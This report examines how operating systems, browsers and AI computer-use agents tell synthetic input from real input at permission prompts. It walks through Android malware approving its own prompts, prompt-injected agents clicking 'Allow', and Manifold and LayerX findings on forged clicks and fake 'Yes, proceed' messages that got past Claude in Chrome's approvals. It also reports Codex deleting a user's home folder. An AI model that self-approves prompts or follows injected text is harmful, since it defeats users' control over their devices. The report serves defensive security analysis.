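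Less is known about how well Mac privacy prompts resist synthetic clicks in 2026 than about how well they did in 2019. The published research shows that Mojave blocked clicks from programs without approval or an exception. It does not settle whether the camera prompt on a current Mac also blocks clicks from a program with the accessibility permission, which many AI agents that operate the desktop now have. Until Apple or an independent test settles this, it is safer for users to assume that a program with this permission may be able to answer prompts for them.

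## Permission to inject input on Wayland and Android, 2020 to 2026

With Mojave, Apple began requiring permission on a system that had accepted synthetic clicks for years. Wayland's protocol, by contrast, has no request for injecting input, so programs that relied on XTEST stopped working when Linux distributions began moving from X11 to Wayland in 2016. Many accessibility programs use one of them, xdotool, a command-line tool that types, clicks and moves windows. In *Exploring the Fragmentation of Wayland, an xdotool adventure*, xdotool's maintainer recalls that Ubuntu made Wayland its default in 2017 but went back to X11 in the next release because screen sharing and remote desktop didn't work yet.

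Android doesn't let ordinary apps inject input directly either. Both systems needed a way to let some programs through.

### From the portal to the compositor

Hutterer designed libei to bring injection back to Linux desktops under the compositor's control. He proposed it in July 2020, and version 1.0 followed in 2023. libei gives programs that inject input a separate connection to the compositor. According to the project's description, libei (2022), adding injection to the Wayland protocol would have been a poor fit because these programs generally don't need anything else from Wayland.

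Suppose a voice-control program wants to click a button for its user:

1. The program asks the RemoteDesktop portal for a session. Portals are services through which programs request things outside their sandbox, such as files or a picture of the screen. According to ArchWiki's *XDG Desktop Portal*, programs without a sandbox can use them too.
2. The desktop shows a dialog, and the user allows or refuses the request.
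3. If the user allows it, the portal hands the program an open connection to the compositor.
4. The compositor offers the program a seat, which is a group of input devices, and the program asks for a pointer, a keyboard or a touchscreen in it.
5. The program sends a click from its virtual pointer. The compositor normally delivers it to the window underneath, like a click from a mouse.

The portal has no further role after the third step, but the compositor can still pause the program's devices or discard its events at any time. libei's documentation gives the example of pausing devices while the screen is locked. A compositor could also show a warning in the task bar while a program is injecting input.

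X11 programs can still run on a Wayland desktop through Xwayland, an X server that runs as a Wayland program. At first, XTEST did not work there. Hutterer's *libei integrations in the XDG RemoteDesktop and InputCapture portals* reports that Xwayland has supported it since version 23.2. When an X program uses XTEST, Xwayland asks the portal for permission, and if the user agrees, it turns each request into a libei event. The X program needs no changes. Unlike with XTEST on X11, the user can refuse and gets some information about who is sending the events.

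### Informing the window server instead of the application

X11 leaves it to the receiving application to check the mark on a SendEvent click, whereas with libei only the compositor can tell that a click is emulated.

This works well for a password prompt because the compositor can discard emulated input whenever the prompt has keyboard focus, and the prompt's developer doesn't have to write a check. On X11, xterm had such a check but gnome-terminal did not. Hiding the mark from applications also prevents them from rejecting all synthetic clicks, which would shut out people who use voice control.

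But the compositor has to identify which windows are sensitive. It can recognise a prompt that the desktop itself displays. An "Allow" button on a web page is only part of a browser window, and the compositor has no information about the page's contents. The browser has that information, but it can't tell which clicks are emulated.

The compositor's developers must also decide which emulated input to discard. When another Wayland developer asked in 2020 how compositors should handle emulated devices, Hutterer advised treating them like physical ones, "except that you know they're emulated ones", and left the policy to each compositor. If a compositor accepts emulated clicks on its permission prompts, a program that already has permission to inject input can approve its own next request. A program with administrator rights doesn't need the portal, because it can create a virtual device in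 the kernel.

### "Allow remote interaction"

In 2025 xdotool's maintainer tried sending keystrokes through Xwayland on GNOME, one of the two main Linux desktops. Every few minutes a dialog appeared with the words "Allow remote interaction" and a switch, although the keystrokes came from a command on the same computer. KDE, the other main desktop, showed a message that "transient" had requested access to control the input devices remotely. The maintainer found both messages confusing and couldn't find a way to grant permission permanently on GNOME, even though the portal's documentation described one.

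The odd wording probably arose because libei's developers first planned a separate portal for emulated input. According to Hutterer's *[ANNOUNCE] libei 0.4* (2022), that portal "never really existed", and they had instead worked on the existing RemoteDesktop portal and a new one for capturing input. A local script therefore has to request permission as if it were a remote desktop program.

Repeated prompts are a security problem as well as a nuisance, because people who see the same vague question every few minutes soon approve it without reading it. Gummadi and colleagues had decided against prompts in Not-a-Bot for this reason.

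xdotool was also an awkward fit for libei. It starts, sends a few keystrokes and exits, but libei expects a program to stay connected while it and the compositor agree on devices. On X11, xdotool could check whether Caps Lock was on and switch it off before typing. A libei program can't get this information from libei.

Support also varied between desktops. Many smaller compositors use a shared library called wlroots, and *Tracking issue for portal support*, from the libei project, lists libei support in wlroots as "Not planned". Some compositors instead offer virtual keyboards through their own additions to Wayland, so a developer who wants to reach every Linux user has to write for several systems.

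In 2026 a user of Talon, a voice-control program, raised the problem on KDE's forum in *My Accessibility Stack and the future on Wayland*. The user expected they would have to give up KDE once its developers removed support for X11. David Edmundson, a KDE developer, searched the scripts that Talon users share and found that about 95% of the input commands simply pressed keys. He listed four ways to do this on Wayland, but none worked on every desktop.

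xdotool's maintainer joined the discussion and complained that people had praised Wayland for leaving these features out, and that developers who asked for them had heard that their needs were "impossible, insecure, and wrong". Another participant replied that simulating input is "essentially impersonating the user", and that a random program shouldn't be able to do it without explicit consent.

The two positions are compatible, since the maintainer wanted an interface that works more than injection without consent. KDE's developers were willing to go further for programs outside a sandbox. One mentioned a coming meeting about a standard way for all such programs to inject input and record the screen, though Edmundson expected GNOME to reject it. If any unsandboxed program could inject input without asking, the user would have little more protection than under X11, although the compositor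 could still recognise injected events and discard them at its own prompts.

Hutterer's solution to the repeated prompts is to save the user's decision. Version 1.21 of the portal software supports this, and in mid-2026 he expected the major compositors to support it in their current or next versions. Saving the decision is safe only if the desktop can recognise the same program later, and Hutterer warned in 2020 that a program's identity is unreliable outside a sandbox.

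libei itself has also gained features. According to Hutterer, in *libei and keysym/text events*, version 1.6, released in May 2026, lets a program send text instead of key presses if the compositor supports it. xdotool's maintainer had asked for something similar on the KDE forum, and by then had input working on GNOME, KDE and wlroots, through a different interface on each.

### Direct injection on Android

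Android has a function for injecting input, injectInputEvent, but the Android Open Source Project's code hides it from ordinary developers and requires the INJECT_EVENTS permission. Android reserves this permission for software signed with the phone maker's key, so an app from a store can't get it even if the user wants to grant it. The Android Open Source Project's *Add tests for input injection from various sources* describes tests that check that apps without the permission can't inject events, while Android's own testing tools can. A phone maker can also give an AI agent this access, as one did with the Doubao assistant in 2025.

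Other apps have to use an accessibility service. Once the user turns the service on in Android's settings, the app can read what other apps display, press their buttons and inject touches at any point on the screen. Android malware asks for this access so that it can approve later permission prompts itself, as Cerberus and BRATA do.

Android malware that has accessibility permission can also make it hard for the user to revoke it. According to MITRE ATT&CK, Mandrake uses its accessibility service to stop the user from removing the permission. Riltok closes the phone's security settings, and Gustuff presses the Back button when it detects that an antivirus app is open. SharkBot uses injected touches to get past multi-factor authentication, the extra check that many banks require at sign-in.

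### What verifyInputEvent verifies

Android 11, released in 2020, added a function named verifyInputEvent, which lets an app check that an event came from the system. Its basis is a secret key held by Android's input dispatcher, the component that sends events to apps. e Foundation's copy of the Android code shows how it works:

1. Before sending an event, the dispatcher computes a short code, known as an HMAC, from the key and some of the event's fields, and attaches it. Nobody can compute the right code without the key.
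2. An app that wants to check the event passes it back to the dispatcher.
3. The dispatcher computes the code again and compares it with the attached one.
4. If they match, the app receives a reduced copy of the event, containing only the fields that the code covers. If they don't, it receives the value null.

For a touch, the check covers the device's ID number, the time, the display, the type of action and the position of the first finger. It doesn't cover the positions of any other fingers, the window that received the touch or most of the event's flags, so someone could alter these without causing the check to fail.

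An event can also pass the check without anybody touching the screen, because the dispatcher attaches a valid code to injected events too. Like isTrusted in a browser, verification shows that a particular piece of software delivered the event. It can expose an event that other code made up and handed to the app, but not one that came through Android's own injection function.

A failed check doesn't prove that the input was forged. According to comments in the Android Open Source Project's code, the check can return null "for a number of reasons during normal operation". Android Developers' *VerifiedMotionEvent* states that most applications don't need to use the verified form of a touch.

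The device ID is more useful for detecting injection. Android normally sets an injected event's device ID to −1, whatever number the sender supplied, and the HMAC covers this ID.

This rule caused a problem for people who use accessibility features. When such a feature is on, the dispatcher sends every real event to an accessibility filter, which may change the event and then injects it back. Under the original rule, these events would all have had the ID −1, and a person using a game controller would have looked like a program. OmniROM's *Use the injected device id for events that are a11y trusted* describes the solution. An event that comes back unchanged keeps its original ID, which an internal flag allows. If the filter has changed the event, it must remove that flag.

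macOS had made the opposite mistake with Mouse Keys, which made a program's synthetic input look genuine.

Android also needed to identify events that accessibility services themselves produced, so Vishniakou added a flag for them in *Add FLAG_IS_ACCESSIBILITY_EVENT to KeyEvent and MotionEvent*. The HMAC originally covered very few flags, such as the one for a touch on a partly covered window, but the Android Open Source Project's current code includes the accessibility flag, so an app can check that nobody has removed it. Vishniakou planned to make the flag public in the next release and told developers to hard-code its numerical value until then, but later code still hid it.

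### Sensitive buttons and approved tools

An app that rejected every event with this flag would block blind users as well as malware, so Android needed a way to distinguish accessibility tools from other apps that use the same services. According to Esper, which sells device management software, Android 12 introduced the isAccessibilityTool attribute for this purpose. Google Play allows only screen readers and other apps designed for people with disabilities to declare it.

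Developers can now use this distinction to protect individual buttons and text fields. Guardsquare's *AccessibilityDataSensitive* dates the feature to Android 14, which let developers mark part of the screen as sensitive to hide it from services that were not approved tools. Android Developers Blog (2025) presented it as a new defence in Android 16. The dates may differ because Google closed a gap in between that had let a service inject a touch at a sensitive button's position, even though the service could not read the button.

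Norman, in *Stop non-tool A11yServices from injecting gestures onto sensitive views*, closed this gap with a second flag, which marks touches from declared accessibility tools. Android's standard code for buttons and other screen elements now checks both flags:

| Source of the touch | Mark on the event | Result on a sensitive button |
|---|---|---|
| The user's finger | the touchscreen's device ID | accepted |
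| Software with INJECT_EVENTS | device ID −1 | accepted |
| A declared accessibility tool | both accessibility flags | accepted |
| Another accessibility service | the general accessibility flag only | ignored |

Norman tried this on the "Security & Privacy" page of Android's settings. A swipe from a test service worked only when the service declared itself an accessibility tool.

This design avoids a weakness of X11 and one of Wayland. The app's developer marks the sensitive button, so the system doesn't have to guess what is on the screen, and Android supplies the code that checks each touch. According to Android Developers, the protection also applies automatically to buttons that already ignore touches when another app's window covers them. An engineer at the bank Revolut said the company had built its own defence against accessibility malware and could now gradually replace it.

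The check doesn't stop software that has INJECT_EVENTS, and it relies on apps to declare their purpose honestly, so malware could claim to be an accessibility tool. Google says its store will reject such an app and Play Protect, its malware scanner, will block it on users' phones, but both protections depend on Google recognising the malware.

In 2026 Google tested a stricter rule for Advanced Protection, a mode for people at high risk of attack. The Hacker News' *Android Accessibility API Security* (2026) compares the mode to Apple's Lockdown Mode because users choose to give up some functions for more security. In February, Android Authority's *Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps* (2026) reported that the mode would let users grant accessibility access only to accessibility tools, and would revoke access that other apps already had.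 Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps that misuse accessibility* reported that the restriction took effect in the second beta of Android 17. Automation apps and some alternative home screens lose functions under it. For people who had turned the mode on, the restriction would also stop malware that had tricked them into granting access, unless the malware had declared itself an accessibility tool.

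Google has also restricted what apps may do with accessibility access. Google Play (2025) announced that, from 28 January 2026, apps may not use the accessibility interface to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions". Google's reasons were that such apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. Google Play still allows automation that follows fixed rules written by a person, such as pressing a particular button every morning, but it doesn't allow an AI agent to decide for itself which button to press. The touches carry the same flag in both cases, so Android can't tell them apart, and Google has to enforce the policy when it reviews apps for its store.

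## AI agents on desktop computers, 2024 to 2026

Google bars AI agents in its app store from using Android's accessibility interface. On desktop computers, companies that make such agents ask users to grant the equivalent permission. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a computer-use agent for developers in October 2024. By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub all offered agents that click and type on an ordinary Mac or Windows PC.

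Z Potentials' *深度｜a16z对谈OpenAI产品负责人* (2026) reports an interview with Ari Weinstein and James Sun, who work on computer use at OpenAI. They said that since the Astra model arrived, OpenAI's agent has been able to do anything a person can do with a computer, and faster than an ordinary user. An agent with that ability can find the "Allow" button in a permission prompt.

### From a screenshot to a click

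The model itself has no connection to the mouse or keyboard. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build agents, describes a loop between the model and a controlling program called a harness:

1. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model along with the user's task.
2. The model returns one or more actions, such as a click at a certain position or some text to type.
3. The harness carries out the actions in order.
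4. The harness takes a new screenshot and sends it back. The loop ends when the model returns no more actions.

The model's answer becomes input only in the third step, when the harness calls an injection function. The harness can use SendInput on Windows, Core Graphics on a Mac, or XTEST on X11. The operating system receives the same call it would get from a macro program, and the call contains no information about the task or who set it.

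The harness may also have to convert the position the model chooses. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shrinks screenshots before the model sees them. In Anthropic's example, a 3456-by-2234-pixel screenshot from a 16-inch MacBook Pro shrinks to about 1372 by 887. If the model chooses a point 600 pixels across and 400 down, the same point on the full-size screenshot is about 1511 across and 1007 down, so a harness that doesn't convert the position will click on the wrong thing.

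When the model returns several actions at once, OpenAI tells developers to run all of them before taking the next screenshot. This could recreate Ruderman's 2004 attack, in which a dialog appeared while someone was typing and received their keystrokes. If a permission prompt appears after the first action, the harness still sends the rest, and an Enter key meant for a form may press "Allow" before the model has received a screenshot of the prompt.

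Some agents may not need to click. On a Mac, a program with the accessibility permission can send another program a request to press one of its buttons. The button works as usual, but the request creates no mouse event that could carry an origin mark.

### A virtual machine or the user's own desktop

OpenAI advises developers to run agents in an isolated browser, a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside the real one). Its sample environment is an Ubuntu desktop with Firefox and an X server with no physical screen.

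An agent on a simulated computer meets few of the protections that X, Windows and macOS have built up. An ordinary X server accepts XTEST clicks from any client, and the developer who set up the simulated computer can grant other permissions in advance. If the harness sends clicks through a virtual machine's emulated mouse, the operating system receives them through a driver and treats them as hardware input.

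This matters little, because the agent's clicks stay inside the simulated computer and can't reach a prompt on the real one. That isolation protects the user whether or not the clicks look like hardware input. In a later example from OpenAI, the agent's desktop has no access to the real computer's files or passwords. A person watches the desktop through a viewer that has no password, so OpenAI recommends this setup only on a computer with one trusted user.

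But an isolated desktop lacks the user's documents and signed-in applications, which are often why people want an agent. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* instead describes an agent for office work that operates the user's own applications, with "no sandbox" between the agent and those applications.

An agent running on the user's own desktop is subject to the operating system's protections: accessibility and screen recording permissions on a Mac, the desktop portal's permission dialog on Wayland, and integrity levels on Windows.

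Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, noted that users must grant most of these permissions before an agent can act on their computer. After that, desktop systems offer few boundaries, because people do all their work under one user account. Alpert found no good way to give an agent access to everything except a password manager, a bank and a few files of secret keys, and preferred virtual machines or separate credentials for agents.

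### Who sent the click, and on whose behalf

Suppose a user tells an agent to join a video call. The video-calling program asks for access to the camera, and the agent clicks "Allow". Later, the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions to start a call and switch on the camera, and it follows them. Planting instructions in material the model reads is called prompt injection. Despite the name, the attack doesn't involve injecting clicks or keystrokes into the system. Malware could also click "Allow" without using the agent.

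The table shows what Windows and macOS can determine about each click if neither the agent nor the malware has UIAccess, the privilege that makes Windows treat injected clicks as hardware input.

| Cause of the click on "Allow" | Origin according to Windows | Sender according to macOS | Did the user want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user presses the mouse button | hardware | the system | yes |
| The agent follows the user's request | injected | the agent | yes |
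| The agent follows the web page's text | injected | the agent | no |
| Malware clicks for itself | injected | the malware | no |

A dialog that rejects injected input blocks the malware and the trick on the web page, but it also blocks the click that the user asked for. Accepting injected input would allow that click but leave the dialog with no protection against either attack.

Checking which program sent a click helps against malware. macOS lets only approved programs send clicks, so it can accept the agent and refuse an unknown program. But the agent sends both the clicks the user wanted and those a web page caused. To tell them apart, macOS would need the model's reason for each click, which a mouse event doesn't contain.

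An accessibility grant covers every later click until the user withdraws it, and it may also cover more programs than the user expects. OpenClaw's *macOS permissions*, part of the documentation for an AI agent with a Mac app, explains that macOS ties each grant to the program's signature, identifier and disk location. Many agents are written in JavaScript and run inside a shared program called node. If the user grants accessibility permission to node, any other script run by the same copy of node may inherit it. macOS would then treat the agent and a malicious script as the same sender. OpenClaw therefore recommends granting the permission only to a signed app with its own identifier.

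macOS also records the permission to send events separately from accessibility and screen recording, according to OpenClaw, so an agent may be able to take screenshots but not click. These divisions limit the kinds of action open to a program. They don't limit which buttons it may press.

### Could agents leave system prompts alone?

Agents might leave the operating system's permission prompts to the user. The system usually shows a prompt only once for each program and each kind of access, so answering it takes little effort. Someone who lets an agent fill in forms and sort files may still want to decide personally which programs can use the camera. Refusing synthetic clicks at these prompts would stop both malware and an agent misled by a web page from granting access.

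This rule is good for users who are at the computer, but it works less well for those who have left the agent to work alone. For example, OpenAI recommends computer use for testing Mac apps, and a new app may request access to the camera or microphone during the test. The agent then has to wait until somebody comes back.

OpenAI's guide for developers requires the user to take over for the final step of a password change and for getting past a browser's safety warning. The agent can install downloaded software or change the operating system's security settings itself, but it has to ask for confirmation first. It can accept a browser's permission prompts without asking again if the user's original instructions explicitly allowed it, so some users evidently want to delegate the click on "Allow".

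Rejecting synthetic input at system prompts also doesn't protect users from an agent's other clicks. Sending a message, deleting a file or confirming a payment usually takes only a click on an ordinary button in an application or on a web page, so a misled agent can do these things without triggering a system prompt.

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* reports that OpenAI's Codex wiped files from Macs on which users had given it full access. According to an OpenAI engineer, the agent was trying to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. A check on synthetic clicks would not have stopped this, because the agent had the user's permission.

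The rule is therefore worth having for the few prompts people want to answer themselves. For all other clicks, users depend on limits the agent's maker built into the product.

### What limits Codex on a Mac

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gained computer use on macOS in April 2026 and on Windows in late May, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows*. By August, OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* described the feature as part of the ChatGPT desktop app, with the same Mac permissions.

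OpenAI's *Computer Use* documentation for Codex describes two layers of approval. The user first grants Codex the accessibility and screen recording permissions in macOS. Codex then asks before it uses each application, unless the user has chosen "Always allow" for that application.

Codex can't operate terminal applications or its own window, because it could use them to get around its security rules. It could run commands in a terminal outside the sandbox that normally confines them, or approve its own requests in its own window. OpenAI also says the feature can't authenticate as an administrator or "approve security and privacy permission prompts".

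OpenAI doesn't explain how it enforces each limit, but comparisons with other products provide most of the answer. heise online's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* notes that an app with the two macOS permissions can in principle do anything on the computer, and that Codex itself asks the user which applications it may use. OpenWork's *Use desktop apps* describes another Mac agent that needs the same two permissions and asks for no further approval. So macOS doesn't require approval for each application. It also doesn't keep agents out of terminals, since Claude Code can click in them.

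| Limit on Codex | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| No clicks or typing without the accessibility permission | macOS |
| No screenshots without the screen recording permission | macOS |
| Only applications that the user has approved | Codex |
| No terminals and no control of Codex itself | Codex |
| No administrator authentication | macOS, if Codex has no password to enter; possibly Codex as well |
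| No approval of privacy prompts | not established; Codex, macOS or both |

OpenAI's statement about privacy prompts therefore doesn't settle whether another program with the accessibility permission could answer them.

Users can loosen the limits that Codex itself enforces. TechFinitive's reviewer found an option that lets ChatGPT use any application. According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, company administrators can prevent some of this by allowing only certain applications and stopping employees from saving "Always allow". On Windows, administrators' rules for ordinary programs check the verified publisher and product details, so renaming a file is not enough to get around them.

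In October, GitHub (2026) adopted much the same design for Copilot, its coding assistant. On macOS and Windows, Copilot asks the user before it controls an application, and on macOS it also needs the two system permissions.

Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Computer Use on Windows*, reports that Codex works only in the foreground on Windows, so the user has to run it in a virtual machine or leave the computer to it. Codex also can't answer User Account Control prompts, which appear before Windows gives a program administrator rights. By default, Windows shows these prompts on a separate secure desktop that ordinary programs can't send clicks to.

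### When a real key press locks the Mac

In May 2026 OpenAI added a feature called locked use, which lets Codex operate a Mac after its screen has locked. The user has to turn it on, and can then start tasks from a phone. Previously, according to heise online, the Mac had to stay unlocked for remote tasks, which was insecure.

To use a locked Mac, Codex needs the Accessibility and screen recording permissions and also installs an authorization plug-in, a component that takes part in unlocking macOS. When a task needs an application, Codex checks that the request belongs to a task in progress and unlocks the Mac for a short time. It covers every display while it works. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* describes a picture of the cover, which has the text "Codex is Using Your Mac" and a prompt to press a key or click to unlock.

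If Codex detects local keyboard or pointer input during this time, it locks the Mac again. It then won't unlock the Mac automatically until the user has unlocked it by hand.

A protected permission prompt accepts hardware input and refuses synthetic input. Locked use reverses this, because Codex is sending the clicks itself. It treats synthetic input as normal and a real key press as a sign that somebody may be trying to use the unlocked Mac. Codex doesn't need to identify who pressed the key, since the Mac returns to the lock screen either way and only the owner has the password.

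Forging hardware input is also much less useful to an attacker during locked use than at a permission prompt. A synthetic click that passes for a real one at a prompt may give the attacker access to the camera, but during locked use it stops the agent's task and locks the computer.

A program already running on the Mac could be more of a problem if it sent its own synthetic clicks while the desktop was unlocked. OpenAI says other programs can't use the feature to unlock the Mac, but it doesn't say whether their clicks would make it relock. The program would need its own accessibility permission, though, which would also let it act whenever the owner had unlocked the Mac.

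OpenClaw is more cautious and ends any computer-use task in progress when the Mac locks. It doesn't unlock the Mac, and it doesn't resume the task after the user signs in. Companies that use Codex can forbid locked use, but OpenAI warns that the ban doesn't turn the feature off on Macs where an employee has already enabled it.

### Where Anthropic draws the line

Anthropic's desktop agent first looks for a direct connection to the service it needs, such as Gmail or Slack, and then tries a browser. If neither works, it clicks and types in the user's applications. Anthropic advises particular caution with this last method because it lacks the permission checks that apply to the agent's other tools.

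As with Codex, the user approves each application. Anthropic blocks some investment and cryptocurrency applications by default, and users can block others. Anthropic also trains Claude to avoid risky actions such as transferring money, but warns users that this training is not a substitute for blocking sensitive applications.

In Claude Code, each approval lasts for one session, and the amount of control depends on the application. According to the documentation from May 2026, Claude can look at browsers and trading platforms but not operate them. In terminals it can click but not type. It can fully control most other applications, including System Settings, where the user sees a warning that Claude will be able to change system settings.

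System Settings also contains the switches for camera and microphone access. Even if macOS refused every synthetic click on a camera prompt, an agent that can reach these switches might be able to grant the same access there. To prevent this, macOS would have to protect the switches as well as the prompt, or Anthropic would have to keep Claude from using them.

Approval by application also has gaps. If Claude clicks a link in an approved email program, the link may open in Chrome, which the user hasn't approved. Anthropic can hide the Chrome window from Claude but can't prevent the link from opening.

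Claude responds less abruptly to a person using the keyboard than Codex does in locked use. On macOS 15 and later, it works in background windows, leaves the pointer to the user and generally waits while the user is typing. In Claude Code, the user can stop the agent by pressing Esc in any application. Claude Code intercepts the key press before it reaches other applications, so an attacker can't use prompt injection to dismiss a dialog with Esc.

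### Giving the agent its own session

Microsoft has tried to separate the agent from the user before either produces any input. In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025), it announced that agents would get their own standard accounts, which lack administrator rights. In a preview version of Windows, described in Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the agent signs in to a separate session with its own desktop, called an agent workspace, and works there while the user continues in theirs.

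Windows keeps each session's input separate. If the agent calls SendInput, the click goes to the agent's own desktop and can't reach a dialog on the user's desktop. Giving the agent a separate account also lets Windows control actions that a mark on a click can't cover, such as opening a file or starting a program. If Codex had been running under a separate account when it tried to delete a home folder, Windows could have checked whether that account had permission to delete the files.

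By default, Windows asks the user before an agent can read or change files in six common personal folders, including Documents, Downloads and Pictures. For each agent, the user can choose to always allow access, be asked every time or deny access. The agent can also use any application installed for all users of the computer.

Microsoft aims to make all of an agent's actions "distinguishable from those taken by a user" and to keep a log that reveals tampering. If the user shuts down the computer while an agent is working, Windows may count the agent as another person and warn that the computer is still in use. Microsoft lists this as a known issue.

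A separate account identifies the agent better than a mark on each event does. The agent keeps the account's identity whichever injection function it uses, and even when it presses a button without a mouse event. Windows can also restrict the account in advance, without relying on each application to check for a mark.

But the agent's account doesn't show whether the user wanted a particular action. If the agent follows instructions hidden in a document, Windows can still identify it as the right agent, using folders the user has allowed. Microsoft itself warns about this attack. The agent's account may also not be identifiable outside the computer. If the user signs the agent in to their email, its requests reach the mail provider under the user's account, whichever Windows session they came from.

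As of December 2025 the workspace was still experimental and off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on. Codex, Claude and Copilot can all work in applications on the user's own desktop. An agent working there shares the user's session, so Windows can't use separate accounts to tell its clicks from the user's.

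## AI agents in browsers, 2025 to 2026

When a desktop agent such as Codex operates a browser, its clicks come through the operating system, and the browser treats them like clicks from a mouse. An agent that only needs the web can work inside the browser instead. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, formerly Claude for Chrome, is a browser extension that works this way. Anthropic began testing it in 2025 and released it in full in August 2026. Other companies build the agent into the browser itself, as OpenAI does with Atlas and Perplexity does with Comet. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls these products "agentic browsers".

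An agent in the user's browser can act in every account the user is signed in to. Hackread's *Researchers Warn of Data Exposure Risks in Claude Chrome Extension* reports Zenity Labs' warning that web security has mostly assumed a person is behind the screen.

### Three ways to press "Buy"

Suppose a user asks an agent to order a pair of shoes, and the agent gets as far as the shop's "Buy" button.

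An extension can run a script in the shop's page that calls click() on the button or dispatches a click event. The resulting event has isTrusted set to false and does not create user activation. If the button submits a form, the order still goes through unless the shop's own script checks the click.

Many other controls ignore such clicks, which causes trouble for both accessibility tools and agents. In *Add support for emitting isTrusted=true events from the chrome extension content script*, Daniel (2023) described an extension that would let people control the browser without a mouse or keyboard. Pages ignored most of its events, so he asked for a permission that would make them trusted. Another participant wanted to trust all events from extensions' scripts, arguing that a malicious extension could already record what the user types. Dave Tapuska, a Chromium developer, objected that this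 would change the meaning of isTrusted and recommended the debugging protocol instead.

An extension with Chrome's "debugger" permission can send the browser the same commands as a debugging tool. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, this permission lets Claude click buttons, type text and take screenshots. One of the commands sends a mouse press or release to the page. Kania (2012) proposed it in *Web Inspector* for WebKit, Chrome's engine at the time, as a command that just calls the browser's own mouse-handling functions.

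Like other input sent through the debugging protocol, these clicks are trusted and should produce user activation. But Daniel thought this method was unsuitable for his extension because it starts a debugging session and interferes with the page's scripts.

Code built into the browser can make a click without an extension or a debugging session. By the DOM Standard's definition, isTrusted should again be true, and a full mouse press should produce user activation. This depends on how the company built its agent. If the agent called click() from a script in the page, the result would be the same as for an extension's script.

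| Route | isTrusted on the click | User activation |
|---|---|---|
| An extension's script | false | no |
| The debugging protocol | true | yes, if the standard's rule for mouse presses applies |
| Code built into the browser | true, if the browser creates the event | yes, on the same condition |

A shop that rejected untrusted clicks would therefore stop the simplest extensions but accept orders from Claude in Chrome.

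### A forged click that started Claude

The Claude extension runs its own script on claude.ai, Anthropic's website. When the user clicks a certain button there, the script opens Claude's side panel with a task already loaded. In May 2026 Manifold Security reported that the script didn't check isTrusted, so another extension could start the task with a synthetic click. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the extension in July and confirmed this.

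The button was left over from an incomplete repair. In April LayerX, another security company, had found that Claude's extension accepted instructions from anything running on claude.ai, without checking which script had sent them. An extension with no permissions of its own could give Claude any prompt it liked. Anthropic responded by limiting outside callers to nine preset tasks:

- three practice tasks for new users
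- three tasks on DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow
- three tasks that read the user's Gmail, their latest Google document with its comments, and their calendar

In one of these tasks, Claude searches the inbox for promotional messages and clicks their unsubscribe links, according to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) says the list of tasks "changed what could be asked, but not who could ask it".

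To exploit the flaw Manifold found, an attacker needed an extension in the same browser with permission to run scripts on claude.ai. Such an extension could already read the user's conversations with Claude. The flaw also let it start tasks in the user's email and calendar, which it might not have had permission to access. It could choose any of the nine tasks but couldn't write its own.

In Claude's default mode, "Ask before acting", the forged click loaded the task into the panel, but the user had to click an approval box before Claude read anything. For users who had switched to "Act without asking", the task ran immediately. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale, in the default mode and 9.6 in the other.

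Manifold also reported that a setting in the side panel's web address could turn off the permission checks. A red banner warned the user, but only after Claude had started working without the checks. Only Claude's own extension could open the panel at such an address, so an attacker couldn't use this directly. But if a later bug let other code set the address, a forged click would no longer bring up the approval box.

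Manifold reported both flaws on 21 May, when the current version was 1.0.72. Anthropic acknowledged the reports the next day and later closed them. It said the forged click was part of the problem LayerX had reported, and that LayerX's report "remains open pending a complete fix". As for the panel's address, Anthropic argued that the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended.

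By 9 June, Anthropic's internal report on the LayerX problem had been marked as resolved. But on 7 July Manifold examined version 1.0.80, eight releases after the one it had first tested, and found the code for both flaws unchanged. A week later there was still no patch, and Anthropic had not publicly responded to the findings.

The flaw's current status is unclear. *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic's 26 August announcement of the full release, covers the extension's defences against malicious instructions in web pages but doesn't mention forged clicks.

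### Would isTrusted have been enough?

Manifold proposed a one-line check that would reject any click whose isTrusted value was false. This would have stopped the attack Manifold had demonstrated, because the click came from a script. The check would also have been reliable if Claude's script ran in an isolated world, as extensions' scripts normally do.

But an extension that can alter claude.ai could also disguise the button as something the user wants to press. The user's own click would then start the task, with isTrusted set to true. An extension with the debugger permission could send a trusted click itself. The extra line would still have been worth adding, since it takes almost no work and an attacker would then have needed either a click from the user or a more conspicuous permission. It wouldn't have changed the design, in which Claude takes instructions from a page that other extensions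 can rewrite.

The approval box protected users better, as long as the attacker couldn't answer it. LayerX had got past some of Claude's earlier requests for confirmation by repeatedly sending "Yes, proceed" as if the user had typed it. *ThisBash Escape* (Weizman, November 2026) described an extension that clicked the "Allow" buttons on claude.ai for a feature that runs commands on the user's computer. Like the macOS prompts that malware clicked in 2011, these approvals failed because the program asking for access could also approve the request.

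Anthropic handles passwords more safely. If a task requires signing in, Claude can request the login from the password manager 1Password. The user approves each request with a biometric check such as a fingerprint, which a script on claude.ai can't provide.

By default, Claude no longer asks the user to approve most other actions. The newer version of the side panel starts in a mode called "Automatically approve", in which a trained classifier compares each action with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match. Separate detectors scan the pages Claude reads for malicious instructions.

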